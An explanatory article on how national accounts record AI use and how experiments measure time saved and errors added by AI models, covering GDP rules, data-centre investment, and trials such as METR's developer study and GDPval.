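# Measuring What Widely Used AI Models Do for Productivity and GDP

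## What GDP and productivity record when people use AI

Language models are computer programs that answer questions, write text and write software on request. Hundreds of millions of people have started using them since late 2022, and economists want to know how much more a country produces and how much better its people live as a result. Some economists time workers on single tasks with and without a model. Others look for the effect in national statistics, mainly gross domestic product (GDP), which measures a country's output, and productivity, which compares that output with the labor and equipment used to produce it.

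*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper of the US Federal Reserve, reports that investment in data centres has climbed sharply, while the effect of AI on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. The gains may be small, they may not have arrived yet, or they may fall in places that statisticians do not count. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the national accounts record when somebody uses a model, which depends heavily on who pays and where the seller is located.

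### The basic measures

GDP is the market value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a period. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting. If a mill sells $30 of flour to a bakery, which uses it to make bread that sells for $100, GDP rises by $100, not $130, because the price of the bread already includes the flour. The flour is an intermediate input, something a firm buys and uses up in production.

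Statisticians can reach the same $100 by adding up what each firm contributes after subtracting its purchases, which they call value added: $30 at the mill (if it bought nothing) and $70 at the bakery. They can also add up the wages, profits and other incomes that the bread generated. The third route adds up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Imports come off at the end because the spending totals include foreign goods, which another country produced.

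Real GDP is GDP with price changes removed using a price index called the deflator. If spending on bread goes from $100 to $106 while bread prices rise 4 percent, real output has grown by 1.06/1.04 − 1, or about 1.9 percent. An index that doesn't account for improvements in the bread's quality will overstate inflation and understate growth.

Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. If the bakery's $70 of value added takes two hours, its labour productivity is $35 an hour. If a free program that schedules the ovens better lets the baker make the same bread in an hour and three quarters, labour productivity rises 14 percent, to $40 an hour. GDP stays the same unless the baker, or someone who hires the baker, uses the spare quarter of an hour to produce something for sale.

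Total factor productivity (TFP) is real output per unit of labour and capital combined. Nobody observes it directly. Economists subtract from output growth the part that extra hours and extra equipment can explain, weighting each by its share of income, and give the name TFP growth to the remainder. Say output grows 3 percent, hours 1 percent and the stock of equipment 4 percent, with 60 percent of income going to labour and 40 percent to capital:

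TFP growth = 3 − (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 4) = 0.8 percent

Labour productivity in this economy grew by about 2 percent, since output rose 3 percent and hours worked rose 1 percent. TFP growth contributed 0.8 percentage points of that. The other 1.2 points came from capital deepening, meaning that workers had more equipment per hour.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publish a joint dataset on individual industries, the *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026). Its calculations also subtract intermediate inputs. The inputs that BEA (2026) lists for AI software include servers and storage racks, software developers, energy for data centres and materials such as semiconductors.

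TFP is a remainder, so any output or input that statisticians miss or mismeasure shows up in TFP growth, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. If a law office's staff use a free chatbot and handle more cases as a result, the office has more output and no extra recorded input. The chatbot's contribution is then counted in TFP but not identified as coming from AI.

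Consumer surplus is what a good is worth to its user minus what the user pays. A person who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $30. GDP includes only the $20. If competition cut the price to $10, the amount included in nominal GDP would halve, while the surplus would grow to $40.

### Six cases

The table shows how the US accounts record six uses of AI under current rules. The amounts are illustrative. The second case adapts a worked example from *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, by BEA staff Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025). Buyers and sellers are in the same country except where the table shows imports.

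| Case | What GDP records | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|
| A person pays $20 a month for a chatbot | $20 of consumer spending each month | The worth of the service above $20 |
| A software company pays $25 for three months' access to a model and sells a program for $100 | $100, the price of the program, which already covers the $25 | Working time, which the company can turn into profit, lower prices or more programs |
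| A person uses a free chatbot at home | No consumer spending | The whole worth of the answers |
| A person asks a free chatbot and drops a $200 adviser | $200 less consumer spending, unless the money or the adviser's time finds another use | The $200, adjusted for any difference in quality |
| A company builds a $100 million data centre with $60 million of imported chips | $40 million: investment of $100 million minus imports of $60 million | Nothing until the centre runs, then computing services |
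| A lab spends $100 million training its own model | Up to $100 million of investment in research and software, less any imports | Nothing until the lab puts the model to use |

How GDP records an AI subscription depends on who buys it. If a translator buys a $20 plan to help her plan meals, it adds $20 to consumption. If she charges the same plan to her translation business, it is an intermediate input and isn't counted separately from the translations she sells. Even a subscription recorded as consumption may not raise total GDP, because a subscriber who cancels a $20 film service to afford the chatbot only moves spending from one service to another. When a user in France subscribes to an American service, the payment counts as an export in US GDP, while in French GDP the import cancels the consumption, even though the user gets the same help as a user in Ohio.

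In the BEA example, the software company's payment for model access splits the $100 of GDP into $25 of value added at the AI provider and $75 at the software company. GDP would also have risen by $100 if the company had written the program without the model and sold it for the same price. The model changes how many hours the program takes to write, so the gain reaches GDP only through what the company does with the hours it saves. Highfill and colleagues expect the gain to be part of the company's operating surplus, roughly its profit, where no one can distinguish it from the rest.

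Two firms can buy much the same AI model and affect GDP differently, depending on their contracts. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international manual for compiling GDP, has a new chapter on digital products. The draft of that chapter, the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, treats a software licence of more than a year as an asset, so buying it is investment and adds to GDP directly. A shorter licence is an intermediate input, so buying it does not. One-year licences that renew automatically count as assets, for practical reasons. Cloud computing, which customers mostly pay for by use, is mainly an intermediate input. The United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* records an agreement to add the words "including artificial intelligence computing services" to that passage.

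Even a complete record of spending on AI would leave out most of what matters about its use at work. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) compares the problem with steam power. Tables of purchases between industries, had anyone compiled them at the time, would have shown industry buying more steam engines and producing more cotton, but not the factory system that connected the two.

**Free use** is by far the most common case. Coyle and Poquiz cite about 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid plan in May 2025, against an estimated 400 million weekly users, so more than nine in ten paid nothing. If the provider rents $5 of computing to serve a free user, the data-centre operator's value added rises by $5, the provider's falls by $5, and GDP does not change. The same holds when advertising funds the service, because the advertiser's payment is an intermediate input to whatever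 the advertiser sells. The SNA drafters put an alternative treatment, which counts the consumption of free platforms, in a supplementary account outside the main one.

Free AI can still affect GDP and productivity figures. If an insurance clerk uses a free chatbot to settle more claims, GDP includes the extra output and TFP includes the tool's contribution. If the same clerk uses it to plan a holiday that evening, neither figure changes. People who argue that free use hides a large gain from the statistics are referring to this kind of personal use. Economists have tried to estimate its value by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service.

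A **free answer that replaces a paid adviser** is the one case where GDP can fall because AI works well. Suppose the $200 advice is worth $250 to the client, and the adviser would have given it for as little as $120. The client gains $50 and the adviser gains $80. Now a free chatbot gives a slightly worse answer, worth $220 to the client, at a computing cost of $1 to the provider. Compared with the paid advice, the client is $170 better off, the adviser $80 worse off and the provider $1 worse off, a net gain of $89. If the client saves the $200 and the adviser does no other paid work in that time, GDP falls by $200.

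GDP need not fall. If the client spends the money at a restaurant with empty tables, or the adviser sees another client in the free hours, GDP recovers some or all of the $200. It stays lower only while the money and time are idle, or if the adviser prefers the leisure. GDP also falls only if the client is a final buyer, such as a household. When a firm drops a $200 adviser, it saves on an intermediate input, so its value added rises by $200 and the adviser's falls by $200. GDP is unchanged but takes fewer hours to produce, so measured productivity rises. The direct loss to GDP from this kind of replacement therefore cannot exceed what households and other final buyers spent on those services. The adviser's $80 is also a real loss, though it doesn't show up in a total that counts everyone's dollars equally.

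A **data centre** counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later uses the computing productively. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traced AI spending through the US accounts and found that it adds less to GDP than the headline investment figures suggest, because so much of the hardware is imported. The chips in the table's example add their $60 million to the GDP of the countries that made them. Once the centre is running, it increases the capital behind each hour of work, which is capital deepening, but TFP need not change. GDP is also a gross measure, with no deduction for equipment that wears out or goes out of date, so a rush to buy short-lived chips makes growth look stronger than it would after that deduction. Growth from building data centres is evidence that companies expect to sell AI, but it doesn't show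 whether their customers become more productive.

**Training a model** counts as investment because BEA treats research and development, and software that a company makes for itself, as assets. In another example from Highfill and colleagues, a telecommunications company buys nothing from outside, does $50 of AI research and builds $50 of software on it, which adds $100 to GDP even though the company sells nothing. Without a sale, statisticians have to value such work at what it cost, so a model that fails counts for as much as one that earns a lot of money if both cost the same to make.

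Coyle and Poquiz argue that AI undermines any valuation based on cost because it can produce designs, text and software at almost no extra cost. If a coding model halves the cost of writing an in-house program, the recorded investment also halves, even though the company gets the same program. Real investment falls too, unless the price index for such software drops by half.

In the United States, BEA still treats the cost of producing data for a company's own use, including data for training AI models, as a running expense. Its director announced in April that BEA plans to count this spending as investment from its 2028 revision (Arora 2026). BEA's trial estimates, in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, suggest that the change would have raised measured US growth by an average of 0.07 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2024.

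The Brookings article *Counting AI* says the national accounts mostly treat spending on models, private datasets, prompt libraries and the routines firms build around them as running costs. That is too sweeping for the models themselves, because the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) counts much spending on research and software as investment. The article is right about retraining staff and reorganising work, which may well be the larger expense for firms that use AI but don't make it.

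### Where AI sits in the official classification

The UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) contains a resolution on the 2025 edition of the SNA, which updates the manual for globalisation and digital products. The draft chapter defines AI as a program, or a system controlled by a program, that recognises, reasons, communicates and predicts in ways that emulate people. It classifies AI as a special type of software, in an asset group called "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems".

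Statisticians classify an AI system, such as a fraud-detection model, as software because software controls it, even though the system often includes data and hardware. Equipment that contains AI, such as a warehouse robot, still counts as equipment. Statisticians record training data separately when the owner could reuse them. If the owner assembled the data for one model and cannot reuse them, their cost may be included in the model's. When a model improves through use, statisticians record no investment for the improvement, though they may assume a longer life for the asset.

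Countries do not have to publish AI separately, but the United Nations drafters encourage an "of which" item, a sub-line under software that shows how much of the total is AI. In slides for an International Monetary Fund event, Strassner writes that the item is meant to let countries distinguish AI from other software when that is useful for analysis. The sub-line would cover only AI recorded as an asset, so it would exclude monthly subscriptions, short licences and free use.

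The US accounts have no separate line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels state, and BEA does not regard AI as a type of asset. BEA records AI as research, software, chips and servers, and services that one firm buys from another, and each of those categories also includes much that is unrelated to AI. The tables that underlie GDP contain thousands of products in very uneven detail. They separate three kinds of circular saw blade for woodworking, as Highfill and colleagues mention, but have a single category for all engineering services and none that is only AI.

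The government mostly does not collect the data needed to split the categories. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips. The official survey of business research asked about AI in 2019 but has not asked consistently since. The Census Bureau's main annual survey of firms is due to ask about AI spending in its 2025 round, but Goldschlag notes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that only the 2023 results had been published by mid-2026.

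The two countries with plans to fill the gap, the United States and Britain, will do so outside their main accounts. In June, Arora (2026) promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year. Britain's Office for National Statistics is compiling a thematic account, a separate table that gathers AI activity from across the economy, using the approach in its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*.

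Tables like these measure how much AI a country produces. The size of the AI industry doesn't show the effect of AI on the economy, just as car makers' sales don't show the value of being able to drive to work. A country with no AI industry could gain a great deal from using other countries' models. Building data centres for export could bring a country little beyond the construction and the sales.

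### What a testable claim must state

No statistic could refute the claim that "AI will add 7 percent to the economy", because "the economy" might mean GDP, GDP per person, labour productivity, TFP, or consumer welfare. The six cases show that these can change separately. Building a data centre raises GDP at once but may never raise TFP. Free advice from AI can raise welfare and lower GDP. If people use AI to do the same work in fewer hours and then go home early, output per hour rises but output per person does not.

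The 7 percent might also refer to either a level or a growth rate. Suppose output per person would grow 1.5 percent a year without AI and grows 2.2 percent with it. After ten years, the first path has multiplied output by 1.015¹⁰, or 1.161, and the second by 1.022¹⁰, or 1.243. The ratio is 1.071, so output per person is about 7 percent higher than it would have been without AI. "0.7 points more growth for a decade" and "a 7 percent higher level after ten years" therefore describe the same gain. Adding 7 points to growth every year would be a much larger gain, enough to double output per person in less than a decade. If growth drops back to 1.5 percent in the eleventh year, output per person stays about 7 percent higher than it would have been, but it no longer grows faster.

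Official releases are decent examples of how to state the place and period a figure covers. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that US real GDP increased at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in July, August and September. Because this is an annual rate, output in the quarter itself was only about 1.1 percent above the quarter before. The release does not estimate how fast the economy would have grown without AI, since that is not BEA's job.

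That comparison is the hardest part to supply. Comparing today with 2021 doesn't isolate AI's effect, because other things changed too. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in US productivity probably reflects causes that were at work before generative AI spread. Comparing heavy users with light users is better but can still mislead. Goldschlag gives the example of jobs that are exposed to AI and also easy to do from home, where either trait could explain a fall in employment.

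Claims about AI's effects also need to define "using AI." In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in producing goods and services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The share that said yes rose from 10 to 17 percent, and anyone comparing the figures from before and after would have mistaken the change in wording for a boom in AI use.

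An example of a testable claim is that in 2030, output per hour in US private business will be 3 percent higher than it would have been if firms had not adopted language models after 2022. Researchers could test this by checking whether output per hour has risen further above its earlier trend in industries that use the models heavily than in industries that hardly use them. This comparison would miss any gain that both groups shared equally, so finding no difference would be evidence against the claim but would not disprove it.

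## Measuring the time a model saves on a task

Estimates of AI's effect on a whole economy usually start from experiments on single tasks. Researchers give some people a model, withhold it from others, and compare how long the work takes. The results range from 56 percent less time with the model to 19 percent more. Some of that range comes from differences in the tasks and workers, and the rest comes from choices about what to time, which average to report, and whether to check the finished work.

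### Setting up a fair comparison

People who choose to use a model differ from people who don't, and they tend to use it where it helps most. Comparing users with non-users therefore mixes the model's effect with other differences between them. Randomly assigning people or tasks removes this problem. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) assigned people at the design-software company Figma, giving half of 50 product designers and half of 50 product managers access to Figma Make, the company's tool for turning written requests into designs. When researchers assign tasks instead, each person does some with AI and some without. Differences in skill between people then matter less, but workers can hold back tasks they don't want to do by hand.

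The researchers should fix the list of tasks before they assign anything. Otherwise people with a model may split one job into several or take on different work, which raises the count of finished tasks without any real gain. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that people gave AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps by themselves, kinds of work they hardly ever brought to a search tool. If nobody would have done that work without the agent, there is no unaided time to compare with.

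Timing should run from receiving the task to handing over the result, including time spent writing prompts, waiting, checking and correcting. In the Figma trial, a moderator stopped the clock only when the design matched a reference image. Among people who finished, those with the tool took about 20 percent less time. Product managers with the tool were 38 percentage points more likely to finish the hardest task, so the average for the group without it probably left out its slowest members, which would make the measured saving too small. However, copying a fixed target is easier than most design work, where the client's wishes change halfway through.

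Finally, someone who doesn't know which work involved AI should **check the quality** of both groups' work. Stewart and colleagues asked participants to rate their own designs, which is a weak substitute. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues had research assistants audit 188 debt-collection cases from a Los Angeles court. At least three people reviewed each case, and the majority view was taken as the correct answer. They then had 66 law students review cases with or without an AI assistant that cites passages in the filings. Students with the assistant were 25.9 percent faster and 6.0 percent more accurate. The students had more time than the court's own attorneys, who average four minutes a case, so the gain in a real courthouse could be larger or smaller.

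### Time saved, extra errors and the break-even cost

When a tool makes work faster but less accurate, someone has to weigh the time saved against the added errors. *Counting the Bandages*, by the independent researcher Lijo (2026), proposes three quantities for doing this. An error here is anything that the person who ordered the work would send back, such as a wrong figure or an invented citation.

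Time saved = 1 − (average time with the model ÷ average time without it)

Excess errors = share of finished work with an error when people use the model − the same share when they don't

Break-even error cost = average minutes saved per task ÷ excess errors

Suppose a model saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. Over a hundred tasks it saves 1,800 minutes, so it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 1,800 ÷ 3 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to deal with later. A wrong colour on an internal slide would take far less time than that, but a wrong figure in a contract could easily take more. Researchers can report this break-even figure without guessing how long an error takes to deal with, and readers can compare it with the stakes in their own work.

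The break-even calculation also applies when a model makes people slower but more accurate. Goh and colleagues (2025) found that physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and reasoned better. Such a tool is worth using when errors cost more than the break-even figure.

Lijo applies the measure to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, first circulated in 2023, in which management consultants worked with GPT-4. The researchers chose one of the tasks because the model handled it badly. On that task, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time, while consultants with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0 percent of the time. Consultants with GPT-4 therefore saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per hundred tasks. The break-even cost is 11.5 ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes per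 error, which is usually less than a client loses by acting on wrong advice.

Published results use several units that are easy to confuse. Resolving 15 percent more customer issues an hour means spending 13 percent less time on each. Working 1.39 times as fast saves 28 percent of the time, and working 100 times as fast saves 99 percent.

### How much checking is worth doing

Some of the time a model appears to save is time people should have spent checking its output. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a financial brief that takes 90 minutes to write without AI. One compares it with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other only reads it and finishes in 6 minutes. The second analyst looks 28 minutes more productive, but this comparison leaves out the time someone later spends dealing with the wrong figures.

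Lijo then works out how long a sensible person would check. Say that a draft contains an error with probability q, and that finding an error takes κ minutes on average. Correcting it costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. After V minutes of checking, the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error is

q × e^(−V/κ)

One more minute of checking finds that error with a probability of about this remaining chance divided by κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Another minute is worth spending as long as the expected saving exceeds one minute, so the worker should stop when the remaining chance falls to

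κ ÷ (c − R)

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, correcting it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600, the worker should stop checking once the chance that an error remains falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. Reaching that point takes about 12 minutes if the model makes an error in 10 percent of drafts, and less than a minute if it makes one in 1 percent.

In both cases 0.85 percent of the finished briefs still contain an error, because the worker stops checking at the same level of remaining risk. Over this range a better model makes the work faster but no more accurate. A better model improves accuracy only once its own error rate drops below 0.85 percent, when checking stops being worthwhile. Sources and tests that make errors easier to find improve accuracy immediately, because they lower κ.

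Trusting a model too much also makes it look more useful than it is. Suppose the worker believes that the 10 percent model makes errors only 1 percent of the time. The worker then checks for less than a minute and finishes about 12 minutes sooner, but 8.5 percent of the briefs go out with an error. At 600 minutes lost per error, the additional errors add up to about 46 minutes per brief, for a net loss of about 33 minutes. Justifying the decision not to check also takes a lot of checking. To be 95 percent confident that a model's error rate is below 0.85 percent, someone has to check about 350 drafts of that kind and find no errors.

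The model assumes that a draft has at most one important error and that the checker never raises a false alarm. Lijo has tested parts of this model on AI reviewers rather than people. He planted wrong figures in 30 percent of a set of briefs and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to check them. When he gave the reviewer the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3 percent, it skipped checking in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. In another test, the reviewer almost always checked either everything or nothing, whereas the theory predicts gradual adjustment.

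### Results from the first generation of tools

Most early experiments found that people with AI worked faster than people without it, and at least as well. Noy and Zhang (2023) tested the chatbot ChatGPT on professional writing. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server with or without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The consultants in the study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues also did tasks that suited GPT-4. The table gives the results as Lijo restates them.

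| Experiment | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing with ChatGPT | 40 percent less | Grades 18 percent higher |
| Web server with Copilot | 55.8 percent less | No significant difference in success |
| Consulting tasks that suited GPT-4 | 25.1 percent less | Scores 30 to 34 percent higher |
| Consulting task that did not suit GPT-4 | 18 to 30 percent less | 14 to 25 more wrong answers per hundred |

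The Copilot result is the least transferable of these, because the web server was a short, self-contained exercise and the model had probably seen many like it in training. Three large companies gave the assistant to a random subset of 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs, and those given it completed 26 percent more tasks, according to a summary in *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). If their hours did not change, they spent about 21 percent less time on each task, which is less than half the saving on the web server.

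*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is valuable because it follows people doing their real jobs over months. It covers 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The company introduced the tool in stages, and the study compares workers who had it with those who had not yet received it or never did. The order wasn't random, so the comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the tool.

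Workers who used the assistant resolved about 15 percent more issues an hour. Less skilled workers gained about 30 percent, and the quality of their work improved. The most skilled gained little or nothing and did slightly worse work. Some of the gain seems to have come from learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that during outages of the assistant, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it.

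Because weaker workers tend to gain more, an average from one workforce doesn't apply to another with a different mix of skills. In the Figma trial, too, product managers saved about 35 percent of their total time, compared with 17 percent for professional designers.

### METR's developer trial

The best-known result in the other direction comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, each about two hours long. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They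 recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers, who predicted savings of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

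Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from help. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the models lacked unwritten knowledge about how each one worked. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to clean up its code heavily. They also overestimated how useful AI would be, which may have led them to use it where it slowed them down. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising these results to beginners or small new projects.

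Lijo calculates that a trial this small can reliably detect only effects of about 25 percent or more, and that detecting a 10 percent effect would take about 1,350 tasks. Using a statistical method better suited to 16 people, he gets an interval that just includes zero. The data still most likely reflect a real slowdown, but the evidence is stronger for the gap between what the programmers believed and what happened.

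That gap of about 40 points is the best reason to distrust **self-reported savings**. Surveys depend on people guessing how long a task would have taken without AI, which is much harder than noting how long it took. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Survey questions can also leave out the extra work AI creates for other people. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), engineers reported the hours that their own AI tool saved or added, which excludes time they spent on AI-generated material from colleagues.

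**Errors that surface later** are similarly easy to miss. METR's data measure them only partially, by the time programmers spent on fixes after a reviewer sent work back. Lijo finds that this time averaged 14.9 minutes on tasks with AI and 9.7 minutes without. The difference isn't statistically significant, and no one counted errors that the reviewers missed.

### One dataset, several averages

Two researchers can analyse the same trial correctly and disagree about whether AI saved time. Suppose a 10-minute task takes 15 minutes with AI, and a 100-minute task takes 80. The changes are +50 percent and −20 percent, which average to a 15 percent increase, but total time falls by 14 percent, from 110 minutes to 95. Lijo gives a larger example in which the typical task takes 10.5 percent longer while total hours fall by 10.4 percent.

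METR's own averages all point the same way, but their size varies:

- The typical task took 19 percent longer. This is the headline figure, a geometric mean that gives a 20-minute task as much weight as a two-hour one.
- Total hours were 24 percent higher.
- Without an adjustment for difficulty, total hours were 34 percent higher. The coin flips had happened to give the AI group somewhat longer tasks, going by the programmers' own forecasts, so 24 percent is the better figure.

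The Figma result changes in the same way, from 20 percent when each task counts equally to 27 percent when each minute does. Estimating how many hours a company or an economy would save requires total time, because long tasks take up more of the payroll. Many papers instead report an average of logarithms because it is less sensitive to a few very long tasks.

The average effect of AI on task time doesn't show how often AI helped. Each programmer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that METR's data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks.

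### GDPval and the hundredfold claim

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 announcement of the GDPval benchmark that leading models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". The accompanying paper reports much smaller savings when a person reviews the model's work.

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared AI models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which, though some could probably guess from the models' recognisable styles. They preferred the work of GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, 39 percent of the time.

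The experts reported that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, which makes it 90 times as fast if nobody reads the result. Graders took 109 minutes to assess a piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that an expert reviews the draft and, if it is worse than their own work would be, does the whole task again. The expected time is then

4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) = 360 minutes

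An expert who tries the model once works 1.12 times as fast as one working alone, which saves about 11 percent of the time. If the expert asks for new drafts until one is good enough, the expert works 1.39 times as fast. With GPT-4o, an older model whose work the graders preferred only 12.5 percent of the time, one try makes the expert slower than working alone.

Nobody timed experts doing this work, so the ratios are calculated from self-reported task times and from grading times that stand in for review times. The ratios probably understate the saving in one respect, because an expert can often fix a weak draft instead of starting again. Other graders most often judged GPT-5's losing entries acceptable but not as good. But they also judged about 3 percent of those entries catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and the calculation leaves out the harm from mistakes that review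 misses.

Lijo avoids assuming how much work must be redone by calculating the two extremes. GPT-5 makes the expert 1.12 times as fast if every rejected draft needs a complete redo, and 3.56 times as fast (404 ÷ 113.5) if rejected drafts take no time to fix. Even a perfect model with the same speed couldn't beat 3.56 while a person spends 109 minutes reviewing each piece. A model whose first drafts were good enough 80 percent of the time would reach about 2.1 if the rest needed a complete redo. The tasks also came with unusually complete instructions. GPT-5 did worse with shorter prompts that left out context, and at work somebody has to spend time supplying that context.

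### Newer models and agents

Experiments take months to run and publish, so their results describe models that companies have already replaced. METR's 2025 trial used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and by October 2026 Lijo was using Sonnet 5.5. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tried to measure how much the difference between older and newer models matters. He randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 models released over several years, or no model. The tasks took about 26 minutes, and experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for good work.

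With any model, participants earned 81 percent more base pay per minute, and their grades rose from 3.3 to 3.9. Each additional year of model progress was associated with 8 percent less time per task, or about two minutes saved on a 25-minute task in the first year. If that rate held, a three-year-old trial would overstate the time people need with today's models by more than a quarter.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 8 percent figure. Merali's analysis dates the group without AI to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so part of the trend may reflect the difference between having a model and having none, rather than between older and newer models. The decline was about 11 percent a year for analysis and writing, but 5 percent, and not statistically significant, for tasks that involved several steps with other software. Participants could use the models only through a plain chat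 window, which limited the newer ones most. Merali's projection of the trend to the whole economy also requires assumptions about how many tasks AI affects.

The quality of participants' work did not improve with newer models. People working with any of the models averaged about 4.35, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. The best models scored above 6 when they did the analysis and writing tasks alone, so participants using them seem to have made the drafts worse. They may have rewritten good text or copied over too little of it. Most participants came from an online platform and worked for modest bonuses, and professionals who need to keep their clients might make better use of a strong draft.

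Trials of agents are still scarce, and their results are mixed. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports on a two-day trial in which robotics developers worked on industrial tasks. With an agent, they did not finish more tasks, finish them sooner or produce software that worked better. Earlier tests in a more controlled setting had shown that a language model could do key steps of this kind of work. The developers had little experience with agents, and the gap in code quality between work done with and without an agent was smaller on the second day.

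METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, partly to find out what agents had changed. METR (2026) reported in February that ten programmers from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited programmers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, and METR regards the figures as only very weak evidence about the size of the effect.

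Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one did none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without it. METR thinks the true saving is larger than measured because the data leave out the tasks where programmers expected AI to help most. Timing had also become harder, since programmers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

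Assigning people instead of tasks avoids some of these problems. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which 647 customer-service workers handled 680,676 chats in August 2024. The company used employee numbers to assign workers either to supervise an AI agent or to answer all their chats themselves, and it recorded two weeks of everyone's work before the agent started. Supervising several chats at once doesn't distort a comparison of workers' total output. But METR notes that when people are assigned, those who rely most on AI are the most likely to refuse a place in the group without it.

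METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and a return to fixed tasks that the researchers choose. Another option is to stop asking anyone to work without AI. In February 2026, researchers at Harvard Business School registered a plan for such a trial at a large company, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*. It compares agents that employees build themselves with an agent that the company builds centrally and with Microsoft's standard AI assistant. It can show which tool saves the most time, but not how much time AI saves overall, because no group works without AI.

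## Checking whether saved time becomes output at work

A consultant who finishes an analysis 25 percent sooner with AI has spare time, but the firm produces more only if someone uses that time for work a customer buys. Economists look for this extra output in surveys of workers and executives, in payroll records and in experiments inside firms. The results differ a lot. American workers report saving about 2 percent of all work hours, while executives estimate that AI has raised their firms' sales per employee by about 0.3 percent in three years.

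### Where a saved hour can go

An engineer at a firm that inspects bridges might save an hour a week by drafting her reports with a chatbot. If she takes a longer lunch on Fridays, her recorded hours and the firm's output stay the same. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. Fewer than 10 percent of the chatbot users said they took more breaks or leisure, and 85 percent said they moved the time they saved to other tasks. The share who rest may be higher, since people may not want to admit it in a survey from the national statistics office.

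If the engineer starts her next report sooner instead, the firm may still not finish more reports. A senior colleague has to sign every report and has time to sign 20 a week. If the firm already drafts 20, faster drafting only lengthens the queue. Some of the 85 percent may be in this position, because they said they moved on to other tasks but not what those tasks were worth.

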